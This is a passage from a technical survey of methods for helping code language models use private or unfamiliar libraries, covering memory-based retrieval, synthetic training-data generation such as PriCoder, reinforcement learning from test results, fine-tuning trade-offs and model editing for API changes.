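Both models scored 10 to 13 points higher with the memory and an imperfect search than with exactly the right documentation and no memory. The gain varied widely between settings. On NumbaEval, it was only 2 points for GLM-4-Plus with EpiGen's search but 40 points for Llama-3.1-8B with a plain search.

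The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from correcting errors, because the memory also supplies working code, and usage examples help even without feedback. Removing one kind of record at a time affected the models differently. On NumbaEval, Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 46.0% to 15.9% without the records of past tasks, which include complete solutions. GLM-4-Plus lost less than 3 points without them but almost 18 without the records for single APIs. The larger model may need fewer complete solutions to copy from and more of the library's particular rules.

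The form of the records also affects accuracy. ReMem, a general-purpose memory system, stores past requests, answers and feedback together. With the same plain search and access to execution feedback, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 25.2% on NdonnxEval with no memory, 21.4% with ReMem and 41.8% with MemCoder.

MemCoder's feedback was unusually good because it came from the benchmarks' own tests. With weaker tests, the system would store a program as a success when it ran but returned the wrong result, and would then offer it as an example for later tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that a language model could write tests where developers have none, but they did not try this. They also checked 150 of the system's decisions by hand and judged 81% of them correct. The share was lowest, at 70%, for guidelines about whole tasks.

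## Generating training code automatically

Fine-tuning could let a model use a library without reading documentation or stored examples for every task, but it requires thousands of worked examples, and a private or new library has few.

Writing training examples by hand is slow. The 356 tasks in NdonnxEval and NumbaEval, with their tests and reference solutions, took more than 150 hours of work. At that rate, the 20,000 examples that Zhang and colleagues used to train each model on ndonnx would have taken more than 8,000 hours. Zhang and colleagues had language models write the examples instead.

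### Asking a model for tasks and solutions

The simplest method is to put the library's documentation in a model's prompt and repeatedly ask for a task and its solution. Zhang and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-V3 and the complete ndonnx documentation. Of the 200 examples it wrote, 74% used fewer than four APIs, while the average NdonnxEval task requires between four and five. The researchers also inspected the code by hand and found obvious runtime errors in 46% of the examples, often because the code called nonexistent functions or misused real ones. Some of the other examples may have run but done the wrong thing.

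A model that doesn't know a library tends to invent easy tasks, and the training examples it writes contain the same mistakes as its ordinary answers. Asking it repeatedly for examples doesn't cover the whole library. When Qwen2.5-Coder-7B generated a training set this way, it used only 72 of ndonnx's 179 APIs.

### How PriCoder builds its examples

Zhang and colleagues designed a system called PriCoder to fix both problems. It starts with simple examples, merges them into harder ones, and checks each new example before using it again:

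```text
repeat until there are enough accepted examples:
    if there are too few simple examples:
        draw 1 to 5 APIs, favouring those used least so far
        ask the model for a task and solution based on them
    else:
        draw 2 or 3 accepted examples at random
        ask the model to merge them into one new task and solution

    discard the result if the code does not parse
    discard it if it fails any test that the model writes for it
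    discard it if a model acting as judge finds a fault
    otherwise accept it and update the API counts
```

The draw in the first stage uses a weight for each API:

weight = 1 / (c + 1)^α

where c is the number of accepted examples that already use the API. The constant α sets how strongly the draw favours neglected APIs, and Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.7. Here are the weights for a library with three APIs and invented counts:

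| API | Accepted examples (c) | Weight | Chance of being drawn first |
|---|---|---|---|
| `divide` | 0 | 1.00 | 81% |
| `where` | 9 | 0.20 | 16% |
| `asarray` | 99 | 0.04 | 3% |

With α = 0, each API would have a 33% chance. Once PriCoder accepts an example that uses `divide`, the function's weight drops to 0.62 and its chance to 72%. Rejected examples don't change the counts, so an API that the model keeps getting wrong will keep coming up.

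Suppose the first stage draws `divide` and `sum` for one example and `where` for another. The model might write the first two functions below, and the second stage might merge them into the third:

```python
# Simple: return each value's share of the total
def shares(x):
    x = ndx.asarray(x)
    return ndx.divide(x, ndx.sum(x))

# Simple: replace negative values with zero
def remove_negatives(x):
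    x = ndx.asarray(x)
    return ndx.where(x < 0, 0.0, x)

# Merged: treat negative values as zero, then return the shares
def positive_shares(x):
    x = ndx.asarray(x)
    x = ndx.where(x < 0, 0.0, x)
    return ndx.divide(x, ndx.sum(x))
```

One simple example uses three APIs, the other uses two, and the merged example uses four. Merged examples can be merged again. In the first stage, the model can ignore some of the APIs it receives, because randomly selected APIs may not make sense together.

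The final training sets contained 20,000 examples for ndonnx and 6,000 for numba-cuda, with two merged examples for every simple one. Each model wrote its own training set, so it could not benefit from a stronger model's knowledge. The retrieved usage examples in the prompt experiments described earlier also came from these sets.

Zhang and colleagues counted the different ndonnx APIs in each example that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote under four conditions:

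| Method | APIs per example | Examples with four or more | ndonnx APIs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request, no filters | 2.27 | 18.1% | 72 |
| Direct request, with filters | 2.02 | 12.6% | 179 |
| PriCoder's two stages, no filters | 4.01 | 58.9% | 179 |
| PriCoder's two stages, with filters | 3.70 | 53.6% | 179 |

With the filters on, the two stages raised the average number of APIs per example from 2.02 to 3.70. Merging probably accounts for much of this increase, but the direct requests also lacked the weighted draw, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging. The filters lowered the average slightly, presumably because longer programs can fail in more places. Even PriCoder's examples used somewhat fewer APIs than the NdonnxEval tasks require.

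### Where PriCoder loses examples

The filters that take the least compute run first. A parser checks that the code is valid Python. The model then writes at least three tests, and the program runs the solution on them in an isolated environment. Finally, a language model judges whether the task is realistic and well defined, and whether the solution does what the task asks.

The table shows the share of ndonnx examples that passed each filter, out of those that reached it. The share that passed all three filters is the product of these three shares.

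| Model | Parser | Tests | Judge | Overall | Generation time on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 97.9% | 43.7% | 97.6% | 42% | 15.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 85.6% | 14.9% | 98.0% | 13% | 23.0 hours |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 82.2% | 21.3% | 96.0% | 17% | 27.2 hours |

The tests removed most of the rejected examples. At these rates, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had to generate about 48,000 examples to get 20,000 accepted ones, and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B about 160,000.

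To check the judge, Zhang and colleagues read 100 examples that it had accepted and 100 that it had rejected, all of which had passed the first two filters. Of these, 99 of the accepted examples were valid and 86 of the rejected ones were flawed. The 14 wrong rejections matter little because the judge rejects only 2% to 4% of the examples that reach it.

If these shares hold for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, about 30 of every 1,000 examples that pass the tests are flawed, and the judge removes about 20 of those 30. The estimate is rough, because with one bad example in a sample of 100, the true rate could be as high as about 5%.

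### What a model's own tests can miss

On average, the generated tests ran only 56% to 59% of the lines in an example and 75% to 81% of its branches (the alternative paths a program can take), so they could not catch errors in the remaining lines.

Tests can also miss a bug even when they run every line. A test of `positive_shares` might supply the values −2, 1 and 3 and expect 0, 0.25 and 0.75. The test runs the whole function, and the function passes. But if every value is negative, the total is zero and the function divides zero by zero. If the model's solution doesn't handle this case, its tests may well omit it too.

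The model can also misread the task and build the same mistake into both the solution and the tests. Suppose the task is to calculate each value's share of its row total, but the model uses the total of the whole table. If it calculates the expected results the same way, the solution passes the tests, and only the judge could catch the mistake.

Tests are better at catching mistakes about the library, because the library itself determines what the code returns. If the model put the arguments of `where` in the wrong order, `positive_shares` would return 1, 0 and 0 for the values above. These don't match the expected results, so PriCoder would discard the example.

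A model can also calculate an expected result incorrectly, which causes PriCoder to discard a correct solution. The low pass rates in the table therefore reflect both bad solutions and bad tests, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of each there were.

Running code to get the expected answers avoids this kind of loss. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters writes its own tasks from raw documentation, such as the manual of the Lua programming language, and an interpreter determines the answers. The model attempts each task four times and trains on those it solves only some of the time. After each round, the system keeps the new weights only if the practised skill improved on separate questions and no other skill declined by more than a set limit. This roughly doubled the model's accuracy on a fresh exam. However, running a program doesn't check whether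 its result is what the task's wording asks for.

### Dividing up the space of tasks

PriCoder gets variety by counting APIs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TreeSynth*, get it by dividing the possible tasks into ever narrower groups. For school mathematics problems, the procedure is as follows:

1. A language model writes a varied set of sample problems.
2. A model finds the one feature that best separates them, such as the type of number, and lists the values that occur, such as integers and fractions.
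3. A model adds values that the samples missed, such as decimals and percentages. Each value becomes a branch of a tree.
4. The system repeats these steps within each branch until the tree reaches a set depth.
5. A model writes new problems for each final branch, using all the values on the path to it as the description.

Some features, such as the exact numbers in a problem, have too many values to list. For each of these, the system makes a single branch and picks a value at random when it needs one.

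With five branches at each split and four levels of splits, the tree would have 625 final groups, and a training set of 20,000 examples would take 32 from each. Taking the same number from each group keeps the model from generating some kinds of task too often, provided that the categories cover every kind of task without overlapping. This is not guaranteed, because the model draws up the categories.

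Zhang and colleagues adapted TreeSynth to libraries by adding the API documentation. For ndonnx, a tree might separate arithmetic from selecting values, then divide each by the type of data. But separating tasks this way doesn't by itself produce programs that combine arithmetic with selection, as `positive_shares` does. TreeSynth's published algorithm also doesn't run the code it generates. All three models improved less with TreeSynth's examples than with the same number of PriCoder's, though the comparison doesn't show whether the variety of the examples or the filtering caused the difference.

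### Generating examples without running them

Some developers can't easily run generated code, for example because it needs special hardware or a complete operating system. *Knowledge-Graph-Driven Data Synthesis for Low-Resource Software Development* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2025) presents APIKG4Syn, a method that relies on documentation alone, and applies it to Huawei's operating system, HarmonyOS.

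It first turns the documentation into a graph that links modules to their classes and classes to their methods. It then estimates how unfamiliar each class is to a language model. If the model gives a probability P that a certain method belongs to a certain class, the uncertainty is

I = −log₂ P

A probability of 1/2 gives an uncertainty of 1, and a probability of 1/32 gives 5. A tree search explores paths through the graph and adds up the uncertainty along each. It revisits paths with high totals more often but still tries less-explored ones. The system then picks two or three classes at random from each of the five best paths to combine in a task.

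DeepSeek-V3 writes each task, and the system looks up detailed documentation for the APIs involved. DeepSeek-V3 then writes the solution with this documentation in its prompt. The final set has 6,400 examples built around one class or similar unit and 1,600 that combine several of these units.

DeepSeek-V3 also supplied the uncertainty estimates, so the search favoured classes unfamiliar to that model, which may not be the ones unfamiliar to the smaller models being trained. After training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 25.0% of the HarmonyOS tasks with the search and 20.4% with random combinations. The benefit of the search is uncertain because this difference is only five tasks, given the benchmark size of 108 that the reported percentages imply.

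The method in *API-guided Dataset Synthesis to Finetune Large Code Models* (2024) controls the structure of the code as well as the choice of APIs. It picks a random set of APIs and generates a random code skeleton, such as a loop containing two conditions. A language model then writes a task and a solution that fit both. The system keeps the result if it is a suitable length and contains enough of the requested APIs.

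That work used NumPy, Pandas and Matplotlib, which the generating model had almost certainly seen in training. These checks would be much weaker for an unfamiliar library. Many of the faulty ndonnx examples that DeepSeek-V3 wrote would probably have passed them, because code can contain all the right names and still crash.

A second model can catch some faulty examples. The training set in *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* has 4,633 examples for the algebra language FORM. They include 1,050 open-ended programming tasks based on programs from the manual and a tutorial, and 1,075 questions and answers about the language. GLM-5.2 checked that the programming tasks matched their code, and an independent model checked the answers. A separate model is less likely to repeat the errors of the model that wrote the examples, though the two may still share some.

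### Using test results as a reward

PriCoder uses test results only to decide which examples to keep, whereas reinforcement learning uses them to adjust the model directly, making successful solutions more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely.

In *Quantum Verifiable Rewards for Post-Training Qiskit Code Assistant*, Dupuis, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) automatically generated training code for Qiskit, IBM's library for programming quantum computers. They used templates covering the library's main features to generate problems with tests. A language model wrote solutions, which the researchers ran with the latest version of Qiskit, mostly without a quantum computer.

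They first used the results for preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. For each problem, they generated 16 solutions and randomly picked one that passed. They paired it with the failed solution most similar to it, so that the model would learn the small differences that make code fail. If no solution passed, they dropped the problem. This produced about 4,900 pairs.

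For reinforcement learning, the main reward was the share of tests that a solution passed. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the algorithm compared each reward r with the others in its group:

advantage = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation

Suppose a group has only four solutions, which pass 0%, 50%, 50% and 100% of the tests. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the last solution more likely and the first less likely. If all four fail every test, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. This could happen often with a library that appears rarely or never in the model's training data.

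Dupuis and colleagues avoided much of this problem by first training the model on Qiskit code, documentation and generated examples. Much of that code came from public repositories, which a private library doesn't have. *QSpark* (2025) also depends on public code, drawing its 522 tested Qiskit tasks from about 10,800 code samples.

Rewards can also be computed without running code. *ReCode* (2025) describes a reward based on how closely the answer's text matches a reference solution. This doesn't require a working installation, but it has the same weakness as scoring solutions by similarity.

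In *SE-Bench*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model a library from scratch. They gave 268 NumPy functions meaningless names, such as `kocito` for `mean`. Qwen3-8B then wrote its own tasks and tests from the rewritten documentation. After ordinary fine-tuning on the solutions, it solved 22.5% of new single-function tasks without seeing the documentation. When a stronger model wrote the training tasks and others checked them, Qwen3-8B solved 39.6%.

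These results depended on removing the documentation from the prompts before training. When Yuan and colleagues left it in, the model solved none of the new tasks without documentation, apparently because it had learned to copy names from the prompt instead of remembering them. PriCoder also trains its models without documentation in the prompt.

Reinforcement learning alone scored 0%, even when the model had the documentation while writing its practice solutions. Yuan and colleagues traced this to two standard parts of the algorithm, either of which was enough to prevent learning. One limits how much a single update can change a token's probability, but a meaningless name starts with a probability near zero and needs a large increase. The other is the negative advantage for below-average solutions, which may erase names the model has only begun to learn.

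After the model had learned the names by fine-tuning on the checked tasks, reinforcement learning raised its score from 39.6% to 54.4%. It mostly reduced guesses at methods that don't exist, and did little to correct function names or parameters the model had learned wrongly. A real library might be easier to learn by reinforcement learning from the start, because a model is far more likely to try `multiply` than `kocito`.

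## What fine-tuning on generated code gains and what it costs

Once PriCoder has enough accepted examples, it trains the model in the ordinary way. The prompt contains a task r and no documentation, and training adjusts the weights θ to make the example's solution y more probable. Over all the examples, it minimises

loss(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | r)

The probability of a solution is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each token adds its own term to the loss. If the model gives `asarray` a probability of 0.02 where the solution calls it, that token adds −ln 0.02 = 3.91. At 0.90, it would add only 0.11. Training therefore has the strongest effect on tokens to which the model gave low probability, and in code for an unfamiliar library many of these are API names.

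Zhang and colleagues trained low-rank adapters. With B and A as the two small matrices beside a large weight matrix W, the adapted weights are

W′ = W + (α / r) × BA

Here r is the rank (the number of columns in B and rows in A), and α is a scaling constant. Setting r = 16 and α = 32 doubles the product BA. At this rank, for a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, A and B together contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the weight matrix.

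The researchers trained a separate version of each model for each library, making one pass over that library's examples in batches of 16. This took 1,250 updates for the 20,000 ndonnx examples and 375 for the 6,000 numba-cuda examples.

### Accuracy on the two libraries

The fine-tuned models answered without documentation. The table shows pass@1.

| Model | NdonnxEval, unaided | NdonnxEval, fine-tuned | NumbaEval, unaided | NumbaEval, fine-tuned |
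|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 20.4% | 48.2% | 10.6% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 23.4% | 48.0% | 16.0% | 35.6% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 15.9% | 32.3% | 8.1% | 23.6% |

In five of these six cases, the fine-tuned model also beat the original model even when the original had the target documentation in its prompt. The exception was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on NdonnxEval. Pass@5 rose by 17 to 32 points, so the models could solve many tasks that they had previously failed in every attempt.

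The gains were mostly smaller on NumbaEval, perhaps because there was less training data per API. There were about eight examples for each numba-cuda API, compared with about 112 for each ndonnx API. Zhang and colleagues did not try a larger numba-cuda training set.

Fine-tuning also changed how the models used the library:

| Average of three models | NdonnxEval, unaided | NdonnxEval, fine-tuned | NumbaEval, unaided | NumbaEval, fine-tuned |
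|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that call the library | 95.5% | 99.4% | 91.8% | 97.0% |
| Required APIs that the solution used | 21% | 62% | 26% | 56% |
| Library calls to functions that don't exist | 26% | 4% | 8% | 3% |
| Library calls that violate a signature | 5.1% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The fine-tuned models omitted fewer required APIs than models that had the target documentation, especially on NdonnxEval. They called nonexistent functions slightly more often than models given a complete list of functions, which is unsurprising because they relied on what they learned in training.

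On NumbaEval, fine-tuning increased the share of programs that ran without an error but gave a wrong result. This share rose from 15% to 42% for LLaMA3.1-8B, from 11% to 21% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 12% to 29% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. After fine-tuning, 66% of LLaMA3.1-8B's programs ran without an error, but only 24% passed the tests. A programmer who relies on crashes to reveal mistakes would therefore miss more of them after fine-tuning, even though more of the programs are correct.

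### Which parts of the method matter

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on four datasets of equal size to separate the effects of PriCoder's two-stage generation and its filters. The HumanEval column shows results for the models trained on numba-cuda examples. All figures are pass@1.

| Training examples | NdonnxEval | NumbaEval | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 16.0% | 85.4% |
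| Direct request, no filters | 33.0% | 17.9% | 82.5% |
| Direct request, with filters | 44.9% | 32.6% | 84.6% |
| Two stages, no filters | 43.9% | 28.5% | 82.1% |
| Two stages, with filters | 48.0% | 35.6% | 84.0% |

The filters or the two stages alone produced most of the gain. Adding the filters to direct requests raised pass@1 by 12 to 15 points, and adding the two stages instead raised it by about 11. Using both added another 3 to 7 points.

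Coverage is a likely reason for this overlap. The unfiltered direct requests left out more than half of ndonnx's APIs, while the other three sets included them all. A model can hardly learn an API that never appears in its training examples. The comparison can't separate the effects of coverage and correct code, because the filters improved both.

The filters also limited the loss of accuracy on ordinary Python. The HumanEval score dropped by about 1 point with them and about 3 points without them.

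After training on TreeSynth examples, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 38.0% on NdonnxEval and 18.5% on NumbaEval, well below its scores after training on the same number of PriCoder examples. Training on unfiltered examples from direct requests gave a similar NumbaEval score of 17.9%, which filtering alone raised to 32.6%. Much of the gap is therefore probably because TreeSynth doesn't run the code it generates.

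PriCoder's other settings had small effects. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on NdonnxEval, favouring neglected APIs raised pass@5 from 62.3% to 64.9%. Mixing simple and merged examples gave a higher pass@5 than using either kind alone, but the exact proportions hardly mattered.

### More data, larger models and other libraries

Accuracy rose with the number of training examples. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on NdonnxEval, pass@5 was 33.3% without fine-tuning, 50.6% with 1,000 examples, 61.5% with 10,000, 64.9% with 20,000 and 68.5% with 40,000. From 1,000 examples onwards, each doubling added about 3.5 points. The first 1,000 examples therefore added far more accuracy per example than later ones, but accuracy was still rising at 40,000.

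A model can be fine-tuned on examples that another model generated. LLaMA3.1-8B reached a pass@5 of 53.9% on NdonnxEval after fine-tuning on examples from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, compared with 50.6% after fine-tuning on its own. Zhang and colleagues also used the Qwen examples to fine-tune models of three sizes from the same family. Pass@1 on NdonnxEval rose from 15.9% to 41.7% at 3 billion parameters, from 23.4% to 48.0% at 7 billion, and from 24.6% to 53.2% at 14 billion. The fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model scored 17 percentage points higher than the 14-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning.

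The largest model trained had 14 billion parameters. The gain from fine-tuning grew slightly with model size, from 26 to 29 points, but this trend is not enough to predict the gain for much larger or newer models. Those models might make better use of documentation, in which case fine-tuning would help less.

Evidence from other software is more limited. Liu and colleagues also found that more examples gave better results for HarmonyOS. Their fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 25.0%, compared with 17.6% for GPT-4o without fine-tuning and 10.2% for the strongest baseline. The lead over GPT-4o is only about eight tasks.

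ndonnx and numba-cuda are public stand-ins for private libraries, and both have usable documentation and run in a standard environment. A company's library might have incomplete documentation, or depend on internal servers that an isolated test can't reach, and PriCoder would then have less to write from and a weaker way to check the result.

### Checks on what the models learned

A fine-tuned model could improve by getting used to the task format without learning anything about the library. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained models on examples for one library and tested them on the other. The two benchmarks have a similar format, so practice with it should help on both.

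| Model | Test | Unaided | Trained for the other library | Trained for this library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | NdonnxEval | 23.4% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | NumbaEval | 16.0% | 12.6% | 35.6% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | NdonnxEval | 15.9% | 12.7% | 32.3% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | NumbaEval | 8.1% | 6.3% | 23.6% |

Training for the wrong library gave no meaningful gain and usually did some harm, so practice with the format doesn't explain the results.

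The gains might also come from generated examples that closely resembled the test tasks. At most 1.15% of the examples in any training set used exactly the same combination of APIs as a test task. For NdonnxEval, the researchers removed these examples, the 5% most similar in wording and the 5% most similar in code, about 1,600 per model in total. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B then scored 46.6%, compared with 46.8% when they removed the same number at random. LLaMA3.1-8B scored 32.3% and 32.4%, respectively. The gains evidently don't depend on a few near-copies, but many moderately similar examples remained, and the researchers ran this check only for ndonnx.

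The results were also stable when the researchers repeated the whole process four times for each model on NdonnxEval, with new examples each time. The standard deviation of every score was at most 1.5 points.

### Training on source code and release notes

Generating examples takes effort, and the owner of a private library already has its source code. Zhang and colleagues tried training on the source code instead of generated examples. Each prompt contained an API's name, signature and description, and the model had to produce its implementation. This made both tested models worse. On NumbaEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 16.0% to 2.4% and LLaMA3.1-8B from 8.1% to 1.3%. On NdonnxEval, Qwen fell from 23.4% to 19.8% and LLaMA from 15.9% to 5.6%.

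These examples teach a model to implement `multiply`, but a user of the library needs to know what arguments to pass it and how to use the result.

Adding documentation and examples to the training data doesn't necessarily help. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KOCO-BENCH*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the documentation, source code and usage examples of recent software frameworks, then asked it to write functions for projects built on them. Its pass@1 was 7.5% before training and 6.5% after, with either full fine-tuning or low-rank adapters. A one-point drop on 131 functions isn't evidence of harm, but the training clearly produced no gain. Full fine-tuning raised the model's score on multiple-choice questions from 19.6% to 29.7%. These questions covered different frameworks from the coding tasks, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they fit the idea that a model can learn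 facts from such text without learning to program with them.

*CodeUpdateArena* (Liu, Pandit and colleagues, 2024) directly compared the two kinds of training text in an earlier experiment. GPT-4 invented 161 updates to 54 functions in seven Python packages and wrote 670 tasks that call for the updated versions. One update gives NumPy's `argsort` a `reverse` argument for sorting in descending order. A solution counts only if it passes every test with the updated function installed and fails at least one with the old function, which shows that it used the change.

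For each update, Liu and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the model either on the notes describing the new behaviour or on four solved tasks, two for that update (each repeated) and two for an unrelated one. The table gives pass@1.

| Model | Unaided | Notes in the prompt | Trained on notes | Trained on solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 4.4% | 6.7% | 4.3% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 2.9% | 10.3% | 3.1% | 27.7% |
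| DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5-7B | 3.2% | 11.8% | 3.6% | 29.4% |

Training on the notes had no measurable effect, although the same notes helped when they were in the prompt. Training on solved tasks worked far better than using the notes in either way. Part of that advantage probably comes from the solved tasks resembling the test tasks, since GPT-4 wrote both in the same way for the same update. Training only on solved tasks for unrelated updates also helped a little, raising DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5-7B to 9.6% on a subset where it reached 34.8% with the standard mix.

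These models date from 2023 and 2024 and made poor use of the notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 58.7% of the tasks with the notes in its prompt, so the result doesn't show that training beats prompting for capable models. Training on code that calls an API teaches a model to call it, but training on text about the API mostly doesn't. This finding has held up better, since later work on source code and framework documentation also supports it.

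### Computing time and general ability

The full PriCoder process for ndonnx took 125 GPU-hours for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 185 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 219 for LLaMA3.1-8B. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $250 to $440. Training took only about one GPU-hour of each total (33 to 41 minutes on two GPUs), and generating and filtering the examples took the rest. Since other models can reuse the examples, moving to a new base model should cost little. A first trial with 1,000 examples would need only about a twentieth of the generation time.

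Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for every other task. Zhang and colleagues measured the side effects on HumanEval and MBPP, benchmarks that need no special library. The table shows the change in pass@1 in percentage points.

| Model | HumanEval, after ndonnx training | HumanEval, after numba-cuda training | MBPP, after ndonnx training | MBPP, after numba-cuda training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
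| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | −6.1 | −2.1 | −2.1 | −6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +0.4 | −1.4 | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | −2.4 | +0.3 | −2.6 | −0.8 |

The average loss from fine-tuning is 2.3 points, but it varies a lot. Searching the numba-cuda documentation for every one of these problems lowered the same models' scores by 13 to 31 points. With either method, a developer can avoid most of the loss by using it only for requests that involve the library. Low-rank adapters make this easy for fine-tuning, because their small matrices can stay in a separate file.

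HumanEval and MBPP don't measure whether fine-tuning on one library makes a model worse at using others, but the transfer test provides limited evidence that it can. Training for ndonnx lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on NumbaEval by 3.5 points, and training for numba-cuda lowered LLaMA3.1-8B's score on NdonnxEval by 3.2 points.

Fine-tuning can do much more harm than this. In CodeUpdateArena, training on solved tasks cut DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5-7B's HumanEval score from 67.1% to 37.3% and CodeLlama-7B's from 39.8% to 17.0%. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, was ten times what Zhang and colleagues used. At such high rates, DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5-7B learned more about the API updates but lost more of its general ability.

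In *ReCode*, ordinary fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples of code migration cut Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, from 84.1% to 70.2%. Reinforcement learning on the same examples cut it only to about 82%. GPT-4 wrote those examples, whereas PriCoder's models trained on their own code, which is closer to what they would have written without the training. This may be another reason PriCoder did little damage.

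### When the library changes

Unlike a documentation index, a fine-tuned model may need new training when the library changes. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues, 2025) lists 834 API changes between two consecutive Android versions and 196 between Node.js 23 and 24.

Zhang and colleagues did not test retraining after an update. Based on their method, a developer could do it with little work by rerunning the stored tests with the new release, regenerating the examples that fail, and training again from the original model. The tests would not detect a new optional parameter, because old calls would still pass, so the developer would have to request examples of new features separately.

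Fine-tuning the model again is riskier, because new material can displace what it learned before. Jiang and colleagues trained a model on one framework and then on another. Its pass@1 on the first framework stayed at 7.1% when the second came from the same field, but fell to 3.6% when the second came from a different field. That drop would fit a model solving one task out of 28 instead of two, so the result supports caution but not a firm conclusion.

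### Editing the weights directly

If only a few functions have changed, retraining on thousands of examples seems excessive. Model editing is meant to change one piece of knowledge in the weights without affecting the rest. In *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025), Lin, Yu and colleagues tested ten editing methods on deprecated functions, such as PyTorch's `torch.svd`, since replaced by `torch.linalg.svd`.

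Their benchmark, EDAPIBench, draws on real code from GitHub that calls the new function. The model gets the lines before the call and must complete the next line. The researchers kept only the cases where the model wrote the deprecated function three times in a row, which left 905 to 1,401 cases for each of three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. After each edit, they checked whether the model wrote the new function for the same code, for a reworded version of it, and for different code that needs the same function. They also checked whether its completions of unrelated code stayed the same.

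The methods work in quite different ways:

- ROME treats one layer of the network as a lookup table and calculates a small change to its weights that makes it return the new answer.
- GRACE leaves the weights alone and stores corrections in a separate table, which it applies when the model's internal state closely matches a stored one.
- AdaLoRA fine-tunes low-rank adapters and gives more capacity to the layers that matter most.

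AdaLoRA learned the new functions best but disturbed a lot of unrelated code. Lin and colleagues therefore developed AdaLoRA-L, which chooses the layers to edit. For each API, it scores layer i by the average squared gradient of its n adjustable weights:

S_i = (1/n) × Σ (∂L / ∂w_ij)²

L is the loss on the tokens of the new API's name. A high score means small changes to the layer strongly affect whether the model writes that name. AdaLoRA-L freezes the layers that score high for every API, which presumably hold general knowledge, and edits the layers that matter mainly for the target API.

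The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's completion contained the right function name. In the last column, the right name is the one the model wrote before the edit. ReplaceAPI, an existing alternative, replaces deprecated names in the model's output with the new ones and has the model continue from there, without editing the model itself.

| Method | Same code | Reworded code | Different code, same function | Unrelated code |
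|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7% | 5.1% | 2.6% | 99.3% |
| ROME | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.4% | 43.8% |
| GRACE | 97.8% | 6.3% | 2.8% | 99.2% |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1% | 89.5% | 71.4% | 49.2% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2% | 90.8% | 74.3% | 88.1% |
| ReplaceAPI | 97.8% | 84.4% | 97.2% | 99.2% |

GRACE mostly memorised the edited case. AdaLoRA-L applied the change to new code about three-quarters of the time and lowered the model's HumanEval score only slightly, from 46.9% to 46.3%. An edit took about four seconds on average across the three models.

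For a simple change of name, swapping the text (ReplaceAPI) worked better on different code than editing the model (AdaLoRA-L), and it disturbed almost nothing else. It was slower, taking 3.3 seconds per completion compared with 1.6 for the edited model. When the arguments also mattered, editing did better only on the same code, where AdaLoRA-L's whole line matched the original in 63.9% of cases, compared with 22.8% for ReplaceAPI. On different code, the figures were 21.4% for AdaLoRA-L and 22.8% for ReplaceAPI. Lin and colleagues compared single lines and did not run the programs.

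Editing does much worse on tests that run the code. Chhetri and colleagues made 140 artificial changes to Python functions, such as adding a required argument to `heappush`, installed the changed versions, and applied seven editing methods to three models of about 7 billion parameters. Many programs passed only because they avoided the changed function. On a set of problems where CodeLlama-7B had used the function before the edit, GRACE reached a pass@5 of 41%, but the passing solutions used the updated function correctly for only 13% of the problems. Where a solution had to use the function, no method exceeded 20% on any model, but all of those scores are multiples of ten, so the set of problems was probably very small.

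After a series of edits, ROME, MEMIT, PMET and MALMEN all had a pass@5 of zero on new problems with every model, and some of the edited models produced only repeated fragments of text. Simple fine-tuning of one layer kept 26% to 42%, and GRACE kept 52% to 58%. GRACE probably did better because it leaves the weights alone and, as EDAPIBench shows, rarely affects new code. Chhetri and colleagues did not test AdaLoRA-L, and neither team compared editing with retraining on generated examples. For a release that changes a hundred functions, there is better evidence for retraining than for editing.

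## Training models to use retrieved documentation

When a library changes, its owner can update a documentation index in minutes, but a model that has learned the old API needs more training. This is a reason to train models to read an unfamiliar documentation entry in the prompt and write a working call from it, rather than to memorize particular APIs.

### Two formats of training example

In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a model in both ways to write the line of code that loads a suitable machine-learning model from an online collection. The table shows one of their training examples, shortened, in each format.

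| | Without documentation | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
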